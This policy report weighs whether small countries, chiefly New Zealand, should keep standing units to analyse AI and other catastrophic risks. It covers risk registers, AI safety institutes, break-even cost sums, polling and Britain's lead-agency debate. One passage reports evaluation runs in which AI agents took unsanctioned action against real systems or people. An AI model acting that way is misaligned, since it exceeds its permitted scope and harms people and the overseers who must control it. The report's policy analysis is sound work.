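# Should small countries set up standing government units to analyse AI and other catastrophic risks?

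## What is proposed, and for which governments

Some researchers argue that the government of a small country should keep a permanent specialist unit to study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other global dangers. The unit would have its own staff, budget and mandate, unlike a temporary task force or a duty added to existing jobs. Whether a small country needs such a unit is debatable. It will probably never build a leading AI model, larger governments already employ people to study such models, and its public service has few specialists to spare. But a serious AI failure abroad could still affect the country.

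New Zealand has the fullest record of this debate. In *Catastrophic Risk from Rapid Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (*Policy Quarterly*, February 2020), Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson called for a dedicated New Zealand unit to evaluate the risks of AI and the possible responses. Boyd owns the research firm Adapt Research, and Wilson is a professor of public health at the University of Otago.

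Boyd and Wilson proposed a standing unit because the literature on AI safety grows too fast for a single review to stay useful. The unit would be part of the public service, and they suggested three departments that could house it. It would have some independence and a broad mandate to think about the long term. Its specialist staff would range from AI engineers and biotechnologists to historians and ethicists, and it would have a budget of perhaps 0.01% of GDP to study AI and other catastrophic risks.

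The argument does not depend on any single forecast. Boyd and Wilson discussed six risks for which they saw no adequate policy: the erosion of democracy, a slide into totalitarianism, armed conflict, AI that worsens biological or nuclear threats, artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level ability across tasks), and risks that nobody has yet identified. They did not think artificial general intelligence was a pressing concern in 2020, but they asked policymakers to agree on when to start work on it and which signals should make them start sooner. Tribe (2026) reported in *Should we put the brakes on AI?* that by September 2026 the heads of AI companies were calling for international cooperation to slow development.

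In 2020, Boyd and Wilson quoted Tom Barraclough, co-author of a New Zealand report on deepfakes, who said it was unclear who in government had the job of anticipating such problems. Barraclough was still asking for some national accountability and coordination when Manhire (2026) interviewed him for *What could NZ do better as the clouds of AI apocalypse circle*. Several academics went further and called for a national office or institute, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow*.

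A version of the idea also entered New Zealand's general election of November 2026. Labour, the main opposition party, promised in *AI in New Zealand's Interests* to set up an Office of AI in the prime minister's department from existing resources. Identifying emerging risks and opportunities is one of the office's six tasks, alongside others such as government procurement and workforce planning, so it would mainly coordinate and do some risk analysis. The Greens wanted an office that would grow into an independent commission. The governing National Party opposed a separate AI office or safety agency and preferred to spread the work across departments, according to News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026), which relayed reporting by the public broadcaster RNZ. The vote did not settle the matter. The outgoing coalition fell short of a majority and needed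 the Opportunity Party's support to govern, The Irish Times reported in late November in *Ruling coalition fails to win majority in New Zealand election* (2026).

### Two meanings of "small government", and no fixed size

"Small government" here means the government of a small country, which has few officials and few specialists to hire. In everyday politics, the phrase refers to the belief that the state should do little and spend little. Boyd and Wilson call that thinking inappropriate when a nation faces major threats and has to help get global governance working.

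General objections to new agencies are often made together with objections based on a country's size. A minister who says that existing law is enough and that new agencies are wasteful is making a case that would apply equally to a country of 80 million, while one who says that the country cannot find ten people able to do the work is making a case about size. Even Labour, which favours an office, was careful to say that it would not be a new layer of bureaucracy.

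Official bodies usually define a small country as one with 1.5 million people or fewer. The World Bank uses that limit, but only 40 of the 50 countries in its Small States Forum fall below it, according to its *Small States Forum Members* (2023). The Commonwealth Secretariat's *Small States Digest* explains that the Commonwealth uses the same limit but adds larger members, such as Jamaica and Papua New Guinea, because they share many of the same characteristics. The Commonwealth's yearly statistics on small states include countries with up to five million people because size is a continuum, according to *An Overview of Education in Small States*. Scholars have used a much wider range of limits. Sarina Theys lists some from under one million people to as many as 50 million, and objects that writers have often applied them arbitrarily.

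There is some evidence that no natural population threshold exists. Han (2026), in *Reproducibility package for Population Thresholds And Classification Stability*, looked for a break in economic behaviour at 1.5 million people, using data on emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2024. Economic volatility and openness to trade both declined smoothly as population rose, with no jump at 1.5 million or anywhere else. Han did not study public services, or rich countries such as New Zealand and Singapore, but the cost per resident of a specialist unit should also fall smoothly as population rises, with no clear point at which a unit becomes affordable. Ten analysts would be one for every half a million people in New Zealand, and one for every thousand in Tuvalu, which has around 10,000 residents.

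In this report, a small country is therefore one whose population and public service are small enough that specialist posts are hard to fill and fixed costs are a heavy burden. This includes microstates, but also New Zealand and Singapore, which each have more than five million people and are well above the World Bank's population limit for small states. Advice that suits a microstate may be useless to New Zealand or Singapore, and vice versa.

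Being small is also different from having no developer of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) groups together places that host no such developer, including large countries such as Brazil and Nigeria. They must all govern models built elsewhere, by companies they can neither license nor tax. The problem particular to small countries is how few people they have to do this work.

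### The risks and the existing machinery

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm to human wellbeing worldwide. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, set the threshold at the loss of a tenth or more of the world's population, or damage in the trillions of dollars. Their list includes pandemics, bioweapons, AI, supervolcanoes and nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks the sun and harvests collapse. Existential risks are the subset that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. A government can learn from a bad pandemic and prepare better for the next, but an existential catastrophe would leave nobody to learn from it, so past experience is a poor guide to how likely one is.

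Many governments already rate dangers to the country through a national risk assessment, which produces a public or secret list called a national risk register. New Zealand's was secret when Boyd and Wilson reviewed it in 2021, but it apparently held 42 risks, covering natural, biological and technological hazards, malicious threats and economic crises. Britain published its register, but the edition at the time included nuclear attack without nuclear winter and mentioned AI only once, in passing. Boyd and Wilson saw these gaps as a sign of a deeper fault. Registers rely on historical data and stop at national borders, so they may leave out most of the risk, which comes from rare events of enormous size. These examples date from 2021, and the registers may have changed since. The reliance on historical data is harder to fix because officials have no other data to count.

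AI safety institutes are newer. These government-backed technical bodies test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, in what are called model evaluations, and advise on what they find. Some have dropped "safety" from their names, and Britain's is now the AI Security Institute. Britain and the United States created new bodies, while Singapore extended an existing one, according to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 survey by the think tank CFG. Australia has since set up an institute that a minister described as "a national testing capability", according to Weatherall's *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026).

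An institute of this type overlaps with the unit that Boyd and Wilson proposed, but it needs engineers, computing power and access to models, and it deals with only one technology. Their unit would mostly read, estimate and advise, and AI would be one of several risks it covered.

### One risk through a year's work

In 2020 Boyd and Wilson suggested that such a unit might start by digesting foreign research, estimating the likelihood and potential harm of each risk, watching for signals of change, and holding table-top exercises. They did not include testing AI models, which has since become ordinary government work. To see how these tasks would fit together, suppose the unit studies the risk that someone uses an AI agent, a model that acts on computers by itself, to shut down the country's electricity grid.

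The analysts begin by reading. In July 2026 they would have read a disclosure by Britain's institute, described by Schwab and colleagues, that in ten evaluation runs it had recorded nineteen events in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. The analysts would then ask whether the local grid runs on the same kinds of software as the systems involved, and whether its operators could work the switches by hand if the control system failed, and for how long.

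Next comes an estimate. Boyd and Wilson set priorities by the likelihood of a risk, the size of the harm and the scope for reducing it, and in 2021 they proposed ranking risks by the avoidable harm expected per year. In its simplest form the sum is

expected avoidable loss per year = *p* × *D* × *r*

where *p* is the yearly chance of the event, *D* the damage if it happens and *r* the share of the expected loss that a given measure would remove. Say the chance is 1%, the damage $20 billion and the share a quarter. The measure is then worth $50 million a year. But nobody knows *p* with any precision. At 0.1% the figure drops to $5 million and at 5% it rises to $250 million, so a measure costing $10 million a year is either a bargain or a waste. An honest paper would give ministers the range, and say which evidence would narrow it.

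A test could supply some of that evidence. A small unit would probably commission one from a foreign institute or a local university, and would contribute the question specific to its country, such as whether current models can break into a copy of the control software that the country's grid operator uses.

Then the unit runs a table-top exercise, in which officials and grid managers talk through the attack hour by hour. Such exercises are good at exposing gaps in law and policy. Officials might find, for instance, that no one has clear authority to order a private company to disconnect its systems, or that hospitals have planned on power returning within a day.

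The advice to ministers sets out the range of estimates, the gaps, and the options with their costs, including the option of accepting the risk and doing nothing. After ministers decide, the unit publishes a version of the advice without the details that would help an attacker. Boyd and Wilson regard publication as a commitment device, since a government that has announced a risk must either deal with it or openly accept it. The following year the analysts review the signals and revise *p*.

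### Analysis, regulation and emergency response

Analysis means working out how serious a risk is and what would reduce it. Regulation means setting binding rules and penalising those who break them, and emergency response means acting once the harm has begun. The unit Boyd and Wilson proposed in 2020 would evaluate and advise, and they did not ask for it to have powers to fine companies or direct the response to a disaster.

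According to CFG, most AI safety institutes guide regulation but do not make it. The exception is the European Union's AI Office, which also enforces the EU's AI Act. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had given almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample the power to act on their findings. This lack of power is a weakness if the aim is to constrain developers. It may help a body that only analyses risks, since companies are likely to share more with a body that cannot punish them. CFG raises the same concern about companies' trust in the AI Office.

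In practice, governments mix analysis with regulation. The planned tasks of the institute Australia announced in 2025 included both monitoring risks and ensuring that AI companies comply with Australian law, according to ACS, the country's professional society for computing. Andrew Lensen, an AI lecturer in Wellington, told Tribe that New Zealand should have an institute like Australia's, and he wanted it to oversee and govern the use of AI. Labour kept the two jobs apart, with an online safety regulator separate from its Office of AI. Someone who supports "an AI office" may therefore mean any of several bodies, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

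The Covid-19 pandemic shows the difference between analysis and response more clearly. New Zealand's pandemic plan dealt with influenza. Boyd and Wilson point out that decision makers had not considered closing the border or running managed quarantine, the measures that proved most effective, although experts had warned of coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak. Better emergency services would not have filled that gap, because someone had to ask beforehand what the plan left out. In their 2021 article, Boyd and Wilson extend the new body's role beyond analysis. It would also oversee stress tests of emergency arrangements and be accountable for overseeing measures to reduce risk, but it would not run the response.

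### The positions and the points in dispute

Supporters of a dedicated unit, including Boyd and Wilson, argue that nobody will analyse catastrophic risks properly unless it is their whole job. Others would leave each risk with the department that already handles it, and strengthen that department where necessary. A third group would share the work with other countries, or rely on analysis made abroad and keep only enough expertise at home to use it. The three groups disagree about whether a small country's own analysis changes any decision, whether AI belongs in the same unit as pandemics and nuclear war, where in government a unit would sit, how independent of ministers it should be, and what staff and money it needs.

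## The case for a dedicated unit

Supporters of a dedicated unit argue more from how governments work than from how dangerous AI may be. In their November 2021 article, Boyd and Wilson described seven problems that keep governments from dealing properly with extreme risks: anticipation, aggregation, coordination, politicisation, transparency, adaptation and accountability. They concluded that no existing department in New Zealand had the mix of skills and duties the work requires. Their examples come from New Zealand, but they expect the same problems in many rich democracies.

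### Seven problems, with examples from New Zealand

Governments tend to favour the near term, and their usual tools are poorly suited to rare disasters. Discounting counts a future benefit for less than a present one, so protection against a distant disaster looks like poor value. Officials are also expected to reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practical, which may be enough for floods but not for a catastrophe that allows no second try. Boyd and Wilson's main example of failed anticipation is the pandemic plan that covered only influenza. They think that red-teaming, in which independent experts search a plan for weaknesses, might have exposed the gap before Covid-19 did. Boyd, Wilson and three co-authors had already published the missing idea in 2017, in a study of border closure for an island nation, according to a reference list from the Public Health Communication Centre, which publishes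 briefings on New Zealand health policy. A dedicated unit would have had the job of reading such work and comparing it with the official plan.

Aggregation means looking at all the risks together, so that money goes where it does the most good. Departments rate risks by different methods, so their ratings are hard to compare, and each thinks its own risks are important. They can also miss measures that help against several risks at once. A plan for feeding the country without much sunlight would be useful after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption, but it might not look worthwhile to an official who deals with only one of them. Boyd and Wilson (2026), in *Substantial progress on national resilience briefing*, found that official information was still scattered. One government briefing covers six hazards, such as earthquakes and pandemics, and another, from 2023, covers national security.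 Neither discusses liquid fuel, apart from a phrase in an annex, though many of the dangers in both could interrupt fuel supplies.

Once someone has identified a danger, departments have to act on it together. In *Co-ordination of the all-of-government response*, the Office of the Auditor-General found that before the pandemic no central body regularly checked whether departments had up-to-date pandemic plans, or whether those plans fitted together. Coordination between countries is weaker still. Boyd and Wilson note that most extreme risks have no coordinated global approach, and they want the new body to press for one.

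Politics can prevent or end government work on catastrophic risks. Officials may not get permission to study a danger if ministers fear how the findings would look if released under freedom of information law. A change of government can also end existing work. Peter Gluckman, as the government's chief science adviser, oversaw a series of reports called *Understanding Risk*, which stopped after his term ended and the government changed. Supporters of a dedicated unit see this as a reason to protect such work from politics, although a new government could close the unit too.

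Boyd and Wilson want risk assessments to be public so that outsiders can find mistakes in them. They point to the Climate Change Commission, which faced legal action in 2021 over a claimed error in its calculations. The draft National Risk Report was much harder to check. Officials began writing it in 2018, but the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) released it only in December 2022, in reply to a request. A copy of the letter went to the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about withheld information. DPMC described the draft as "now historical" in *Release of the draft 2018 National Risk Report* (2023).

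Transparency has improved since then, without a dedicated unit. New Zealand's risk register, which was secret in 2021, is now public. The 2025 version listed 14 hazards and 11 national security threats, and DPMC now counts 28 risks. In April 2026 Boyd and Wilson welcomed the change but objected that the register was only a list, with no likelihoods, worked scenarios or plans. Most of the public may agree. In Ipsos' *2026 National Risks Public Survey* (2026), which DPMC commissioned, only 35% of respondents thought government agencies shared enough information about significant hazards, up from 30% in 2024.

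Adaptation is the problem of learning from one's own mistakes, and Boyd and Wilson think institutions are better at defending their procedures than at examining them. New Zealand held a pandemic exercise in 2017 and 2018. Afterwards a group from several departments met a couple of times, and then the Ministry of Health decided to meet each lead agency separately instead. The Office of the Auditor-General found that when officials met in January 2020 to discuss the new coronavirus, they learned that the government had not fully carried out the exercise's recommendations. Nobody had updated the pandemic plan to reflect them either. This should also concern supporters of a unit, because it would run table-top exercises whose recommendations could be neglected in the same way.

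The last problem is accountability. Boyd and Wilson argue that for many risks that cut across departments, no person or organisation is accountable for the whole. Even where a body nominally had that duty, nobody made sure it did the job. The Hazard Risk Board, which was supposed to govern such risks, did not meet in the first half of 2019 or in the first half of 2020, when Covid-19 was spreading around the world.

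### The five barriers

Boyd and Wilson's 2020 article relied on a shorter list of barriers from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. The centre's *Managing global catastrophic risks* (2019) describes one barrier in politics, where leaders have too little incentive to think about the long term, and four in the public service. Officials may be slow to respond to new issues, manage risk poorly, lack technical expertise, or fail to imagine what has not yet happened.

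Boyd and Wilson wrote that all five barriers applied in New Zealand, but they did not go through the evidence for each. The Auditor-General's later findings on the pandemic support the charge of poor risk management. In interviews for *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, several people who work on these risks in other countries similarly described governance as reactive, with better systems arriving only after a disaster. In early 2020, a United Nations official who led health security policy said of pandemics that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". Another interviewee, who writes AI policy, was unsure what the response to a large international AI crisis would be.

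A specialist unit could help with a lack of expertise and imagination by hiring the right people, but it could not change what wins elections. The Cambridge researchers did not present a new unit as the only remedy. Their report gave governments 59 options, from better risk management to more scientific research, according to the University of Cambridge's *Governments are failing to understand global catastrophic risks*. Existing departments could take up many options of that kind.

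### Why supporters do not trust departments to fix this alone

In 2021, Boyd and Wilson gave five reasons why it would "never be sufficient" to leave extreme risks to individual departments. Departments' daily operations crowd out slow problems. Each department looks at its own sector, but a serious AI failure could hit banks, hospitals and the electricity grid in the same week. A department is also a poor judge of whether its own risks deserve money more than another department's. Most have no remit to consider global justice, such as what the country owes to people abroad in a catastrophe. Finally, few look for dangers that the government itself creates. For example, if every agency bought the same AI system, one fault could stop them all, but no agency would have reason to look for that risk.

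These are good reasons to expect neglect, but they do not prove that departments cannot do the work. The Ministry of Health eventually closed the best-known gap with its *New Zealand Pandemic Plan* (2024), which replaced the 2017 influenza plan with one for pandemics in general. Supporters of a dedicated unit can reply that this came four years after Covid-19 arrived, and that a government which corrects its plans only after each disaster is prepared only for disasters like the last one. A new kind of AI failure might not leave time to correct the plan afterwards.

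The complaint that nobody is responsible is the central one, because the other six problems are likely to persist if no one has the job of fixing them. Boyd and Wilson called it an "imperative first step" to give someone responsibility for investigating these risks. If a foreign institute reported that a new AI model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, the health, defence, police and business ministries would all have an interest in the report. Each could reasonably assume that another would take it to ministers, so the report might go unread even if everyone did their own job properly.

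Prime Minister Christopher Luxon made much the same complaint to Cabinet in September 2025. His paper, in DPMC's *National Risk and Resilience* (2025), described four overlapping types of agency role and warned that "significant risks go unmanaged because no agency has overall responsibility" for coordinating the work on them. The first of the Covid-19 royal commission's 39 recommendations had also been a central function for coordinating preparedness (RNZ, 2024). There is therefore broad official agreement that the centre of government had been too weak, but this does not commit anyone to a new unit with its own scientists. The Auditor-General wanted existing agencies to provide the central coordination together, and Luxon's paper clarified their roles under a new board.

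Supporters also doubt that the official categories cover AI properly. The public register includes disruption from AI among its national security threats. Boyd and Wilson describe threats as malicious and hazards as non-malicious and often natural, and they object that many risks to the country are neither natural hazards nor malicious threats. One example might be an AI system that failed by accident overseas and halted shipping or payments. In *New government document on hazards* (2025), Wilson, Kerr and Boyd had already criticised the draft of the official hazards briefing for leaving out AI.

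### What the unit would have to achieve to pay for itself

In 2020 Boyd and Wilson estimated that analysing AI and other catastrophic risks would cost about NZ$25 million in the first year, and compared the spending to an insurance policy. They did not calculate how much benefit would justify that cost. The 2025 Cabinet paper makes a rough calculation possible. According to DPMC, initial modelling suggested that several plausible catastrophes could each cost between NZ$100 billion and NZ$400 billion, not counting deaths and injuries.

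If *C* is the yearly cost of the unit, *D* the damage from one catastrophe and *Δp* the amount by which the unit lowers its yearly chance, the unit breaks even when

*Δp* × *D* = *C*, or *Δp* = *C* / *D*

A unit costing NZ$25 million a year would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a NZ$100 billion loss by 0.025 percentage points (1 in 4,000), or that of a NZ$400 billion loss by 0.00625 percentage points (1 in 16,000). If the smaller catastrophe had a 1% chance of happening each year, the unit would need to reduce that to 0.975%, removing one-fortieth of the risk. Reducing the damage by one-fortieth would be worth just as much. This matters for a small country, which can do little about the chance of a distant nuclear war but may be able to reduce the harm it suffers from one.

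Analysis reduces risk only if someone acts on it, so the target is harder to reach than it looks. In Scoop's *Hormuz Crisis Is A Symptom, Not Story*, Boyd himself said that New Zealand's trouble in the 2026 Hormuz fuel crisis was "not a failure of foresight", because researchers and officials had both examined the danger beforehand. If the government follows the unit's advice one time in five, the advice must achieve five times as much when followed, so the necessary cuts become 1 in 800 and 1 in 3,200. The one-in-five rate is only an assumption, since nobody can measure it for a unit that does not exist.

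The measures themselves also cost money. If *q* is the chance that the government follows the advice and *M* is the yearly cost of the measures, the unit breaks even when

*q* × (*Δp* × *D* − *M*) = *C*, or *Δp* = (*C* / *q* + *M*) / *D*

In this example, the measures, such as fuel reserves or spare equipment for the electricity grid, cost NZ$200 million a year. The table shows how much they would have to reduce the yearly chance of a catastrophe under each set of assumptions.

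| Assumptions | Loss of NZ$100 billion | Loss of NZ$400 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Government always follows the advice, and the measures are free | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Government follows the advice one time in five, and the measures are free | 1 in 800 | 1 in 3,200 |
| Government follows the advice one time in five, and the measures cost NZ$200 million a year | about 1 in 310 | about 1 in 1,230 |

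The measures are much harder to justify in the bottom row. If the yearly chance of the NZ$100 billion catastrophe is 1%, they must remove about a third of the risk to cover their cost. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, even removing the risk completely would not cover it.

In that case a competent unit would advise against the measures, and that advice would also be valuable. Boyd and Wilson expect that the government should sometimes stop existing preparations and spend the money on something more useful. A unit that stopped NZ$25 million of wasteful spending each year would cover its cost even if it never prevented a catastrophe.

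A more serious weakness is that the official estimate covers national risks of all kinds, including natural hazards, and does not single out AI. A unit's benefit includes only reductions in risk that would not have happened without it. Plenty of New Zealanders already study earthquakes, so an extra team of generalists would probably add little there. It could add more on AI, which gets less attention from existing agencies, but there is no comparable official figure for the damage AI could cause, and the chance of that damage is very uncertain. The calculation therefore supports a unit that finds neglected risks, but gives little support to one that repeats the work of geologists and epidemiologists.

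Counting other omitted factors would strengthen the case for the unit. Deaths and injuries would add to the damage, and small reductions in several risks add up. *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance* (Boyd and Wilson, 2025) cites a United Nations estimate that each dollar invested in resilience returns $15 on average. That estimate covers investment in resilience itself, so it cannot be used to value a team of analysts.

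The calculation above does not depend on valuing future generations either. Boyd and Wilson argued in 2018 that allocating money fairly requires considering the people who would never live if humanity died out. Anyone who accepts this has a far stronger reason to spend, but someone who counts only present losses could still support a modest unit.

The calculation is less favourable for smaller countries. In a country with a hundredth of New Zealand's output, a catastrophe of the same relative size would cost between NZ$1 billion and NZ$4 billion. The government could not shrink the unit a hundredfold, because that would leave less than one full team. If a handful of specialists cost NZ$1 million a year, they would have to cut the yearly chance of catastrophe by between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 1,000 to justify their cost, even if ministers always took their advice and the measures were free. That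 is four times the reduction New Zealand would need.

### What the public supports

Supporters can also point to public opinion. Kerr, Boyd and Wilson surveyed 1,012 New Zealand adults in 2024 and published the results in *Risk Analysis*. Their summary, *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks* (2025), reports that 66% wanted the government to develop specific plans for catastrophes such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, and 60% supported a dedicated commission or agency to monitor and report on such risks. Between 8% and 15% were opposed, depending on the question, and about a quarter were neutral or unsure.

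Support rose with age, education, income and trust in scientists, but did not differ much between left and right. This suggests that setting up such an agency would not automatically anger one side's voters, although the parties later disagreed about an AI office in the 2026 election.

The poll does not show how much people would pay for an agency or what they would give up to have one. It is easy to agree that the government should watch for disasters when you do not have to choose between that and shorter hospital waiting lists. Kerr and colleagues suggest that some of the undecided may have more immediate concerns, while others may know little about the risks or believe that nothing can be done. They recommend citizens' assemblies and focus groups to find out how people weigh these plans against other needs. Two of the three researchers had already been calling for such a body for years.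 That does not make the numbers wrong, but a repeat of the poll by researchers with no proposal to defend would be stronger evidence.

The 60% figure measures support for an agency that would deal with bioweapons, nuclear war and rogue AI together, as the University of Otago explained, not for an AI unit specifically. A person who worried only about nuclear war could have supported it. AI does not seem to be the first risk most New Zealanders think of. When Ipsos asked 1,000 people in early 2026 what the term "national risk" brought to mind, 41% mentioned general threats to the country, 16% natural events and 13% the economy. No answer about AI reached 5%. A storm in mid-February may have affected the responses. Even so, they suggest that support for a unit may be broad but not strong, and no poll can show whether a unit would work.

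### Islands and human survival

Boyd and Wilson reject some critics' claim that a country with little influence abroad can do little about global catastrophes. They argue that every such catastrophe begins somewhere, spreads by some mechanism and, if it is existential, eventually reaches everyone. A small country can therefore try to prevent those that might begin on its own soil, limit the spread of others, and prepare to survive. They think New Zealand has a particular advantage in surviving severe pandemics, biological weapons, and nuclear or volcanic winter, because it is remote, grows more than enough food and has plenty of renewable energy. If most of the world collapsed, a few islands like this might keep an organised society going and so keep recovery possible.

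That advantage could disappear quickly. Boyd and Wilson consider the loss of trade New Zealand's greatest weakness, because farmers need imported fuel for their machinery and factories need imported parts. Without fuel for its tractors, even a country with good soil can go hungry. A unit's job would be to find such weaknesses early and work out which are worth fixing.

A minister could fairly object that New Zealand taxpayers would be paying for a benefit that larger and richer countries would mostly enjoy. New Zealand has less than 0.1% of the world's population. If its government funds research that makes a global catastrophe less likely, nearly all the people protected live elsewhere, and they are protected whether or not they contribute. Economists call this a public good, and the Future of Humanity Institute's *Existential Risks* (2017) warns that individual nations will tend to underinvest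 in reducing disaster risk for this reason.

The objection is strong against spending on prevention, such as research to make foreign AI models safer, but weaker against spending on survival at home. Reserves of fuel, a plan for feeding people through a nuclear winter and a way to keep hospitals open without imports would protect New Zealanders first, and any contribution to humanity's survival would come at no extra cost. According to the University of Cambridge, Martin Rees, the astronomer who co-founded the Cambridge centre, argues that countries must act individually as well as together, and that those acting individually set an example. If every country waited for a larger one to act, even the cheap precautions might never happen.

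The island argument supports a unit for catastrophic risks more than it supports one for AI. Distance can slow a virus, but it gives little protection against software that arrives over the internet. AI is also not among the threats for which Boyd and Wilson claim a survival advantage. Preparations for a collapse in trade would still help if an AI failure caused the collapse. The argument also applies to few small countries. Luxembourg is landlocked, and Singapore is an island that imports most of its food. Their governments would need to justify a unit by the losses it could prevent at home.

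## The case for using existing departments

Even if governments neglect catastrophic risks, a new unit may be the wrong remedy. Existing departments hold the legal powers, budgets and contacts needed to reduce a risk, while a unit of analysts could only advise them. On this view, governments should instead make departments' duties clearer and hire more specialists to work inside them.

### How the lead agency system works

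Under the lead agency system, each serious risk belongs to one existing department. In Britain, officials at the centre of government draw up a national risk assessment with help from departments and outside experts. The lead department for each risk in the assessment studies that risk, writes the plan, deals with the companies and regulators concerned, and tests the plan in exercises. If the event happens, the lead department directs the work on the cause, while every other department handles the effects on its own sector. The lead department's minister and most senior official answer to parliament for the results.

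The UK Government's Resilience Action Plan (2025) uses a national power cut as an example. The energy department would work with the grid operator to restore supply. The health and education departments would look after hospitals and schools. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, would collect reports from these departments, arrange for ministers to take decisions together, and send an emergency alert telling people to turn on the radio.

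Ministers defend this arrangement by arguing that the department that deals with a sector every day knows it best. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), duplicating a department's work at the centre would make it unclear who plans and who talks to the industry.

The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that attacks the grid. The energy department would know which companies use which control systems, and might be able to order changes. A separate unit would have to ask the department for that information and then persuade the department to act on the unit's advice.

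Analysis could be worth much more inside the responsible departments, because officials plausibly listen more to colleagues than to outsiders. Suppose analysts there cost as much as a New Zealand unit but had half their advice followed, instead of one-fifth. Leaving aside the cost of any protective measures, the analysts would be justified if their advice, when followed, cut the yearly chance of a NZ$100 billion loss by 1 in 2,000, rather than 1 in 800. The shares of advice followed are both guesses.

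However, the system covers only risks that the government has listed and assigned to someone. In January 2022 an MP asked Roger Hargreaves, the Cabinet Office director responsible for civil emergencies, about existential risks such as uncontrolled AI. Hargreaves replied that no country could deal with them alone and that the government could not treat them as precisely as the risks on its register. He said the government hoped to start a public debate about them instead. He added that AI was much discussed but had no programme of work, according to the transcript in the Public Accounts Committee's *Government preparedness for COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022).

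The following year Britain set up a specialist body, now the AI Security Institute, inside a government department. A government can therefore keep its lead agencies and still create a new team for a risk that none of them understands.

### The British dispute over a chief risk officer

Britain is not a small country, but its officials had to defend the lead agency system in public after Covid-19, so their reasons are on record. The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee, whose members included Martin Rees, challenged the system in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), which judged it deficient and too inflexible. The committee pointed out that the government had once projected 100 deaths from a new infectious disease.

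The committee recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, outside any department and led by a chief risk officer. The office would set standards, audit the country's preparations, commission research and keep a digital library of lessons from past emergencies (recommendation reprinted in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*, 2022). It would be similar to the unit Boyd and Wilson want, but with more power to inspect other people's work.

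In January 2022, two permanent secretaries, the officials who run British departments, argued against having a chief risk officer. They were speaking to the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine public spending. Alex Chisholm of the Cabinet Office feared that the post would lead everyone else to treat risk as somebody else's problem, which would move responsibility away from the people best able to act.

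Chisholm also doubted that anyone could do the job. A bank can have a chief risk officer because all its risks are financial, but the national register held about 130 kinds of risk, and no one person could be an authority on them all, Civil Service World reported. Chris Wormald, who ran the health department, said the person to tell the prime minister that an outbreak might become a pandemic was the chief medical officer, who takes personal responsibility for a professional judgement. A generalist who passed on that judgement would add nothing to it and might weaken it.

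Meg Hillier, who chaired the committee, replied that government already had a chief medical officer and a chief scientific adviser who worked across departments. Another member, Shaun Bailey, said Britain's vaccine taskforce had succeeded by bringing the work together in one place. Wormald agreed that it had succeeded, but thought this was because real specialists had money and freedom to act, and noted that they did not work in the Cabinet Office. The taskforce was itself a new team, although a temporary one, so the example supports a specialist unit better than it supports leaving everything to existing teams.

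The argument about expertise is strong against an officer who would replace the specialists, but much weaker against one who checks whether they have done their work. An auditor can notice that a hospital plan has no budget for nurses without knowing how to build a hospital. In a small country, the argument is stronger against a unit that tries to assess every risk from scratch. New Zealand lists 28 national risks, so a unit of ten people would have about one analyst for every three risks.

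The Government Actuary's Department's *Should the UK have a Chief Risk Officer?* (2022) answers the argument about responsibility. Under both committees' proposals, the chief risk officer would not manage any risk, and the officials accountable for each department would remain accountable. Chisholm could reply that people may relax once they know that someone else is watching, even if their formal duties are unchanged. That prediction applies equally to auditors and inspectors, and few governments would abolish them for that reason.

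The Public Accounts Committee was not persuaded by the permanent secretaries. In March 2022 it called for an independent chief risk officer, because nobody in government was responsible for forming an overall view of the risks that affect everything at once (Markson, 2022, *MPs renew call for government to create chief risk officer role*). The officer would also check that departments were ready for such risks and press those that were not.

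### What the British government did instead

In March 2022, ministers promised the Lords committee that they would consider the proposed office and chief risk officer further, but warned against "unintentionally diminishing the accountability of those most responsible for managing risk". In a reply published two months later, HM Treasury agreed with the Public Accounts Committee's recommendation and marked it as implemented.

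The committee had asked for an independent officer with authority to set direction across government. The government instead appointed a Head of the Government Risk Profession to train staff, improve reports to senior officials and help departments share information. Departments kept responsibility for their own risks.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reopened the dispute by recommending that ministers abolish the lead department model for emergencies that affect the whole of society and have the Cabinet Office lead preparations instead. It also called for an independent statutory body to advise on preparations and assess them. The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, called this the most important of its ten recommendations (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*). In January 2025 the government accepted the need for independent advice but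 did not commit to creating the body, and it kept the lead department model.

In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), Hallett wrote that ordinary departments had limited ability to oversee and coordinate the rest of government. She attributed the failure to prepare largely to the lack of a single permanent body that could give independent strategic advice. She also complained that opaque language in the government's response hid a lack of action.

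By July 2025 the government had done more to prepare for catastrophic risks, without needing a new independent body. The Cabinet Office and the responsible department now jointly led on each risk that could affect the whole of society. The Cabinet Office had written internal plans for each catastrophic risk, including when it would take over the response. A committee of ministers oversaw the work, and eight standing panels of outside experts challenged the official risk assessments. Officials had also published an analysis of 26 slower, long-term risks, some of them technological.

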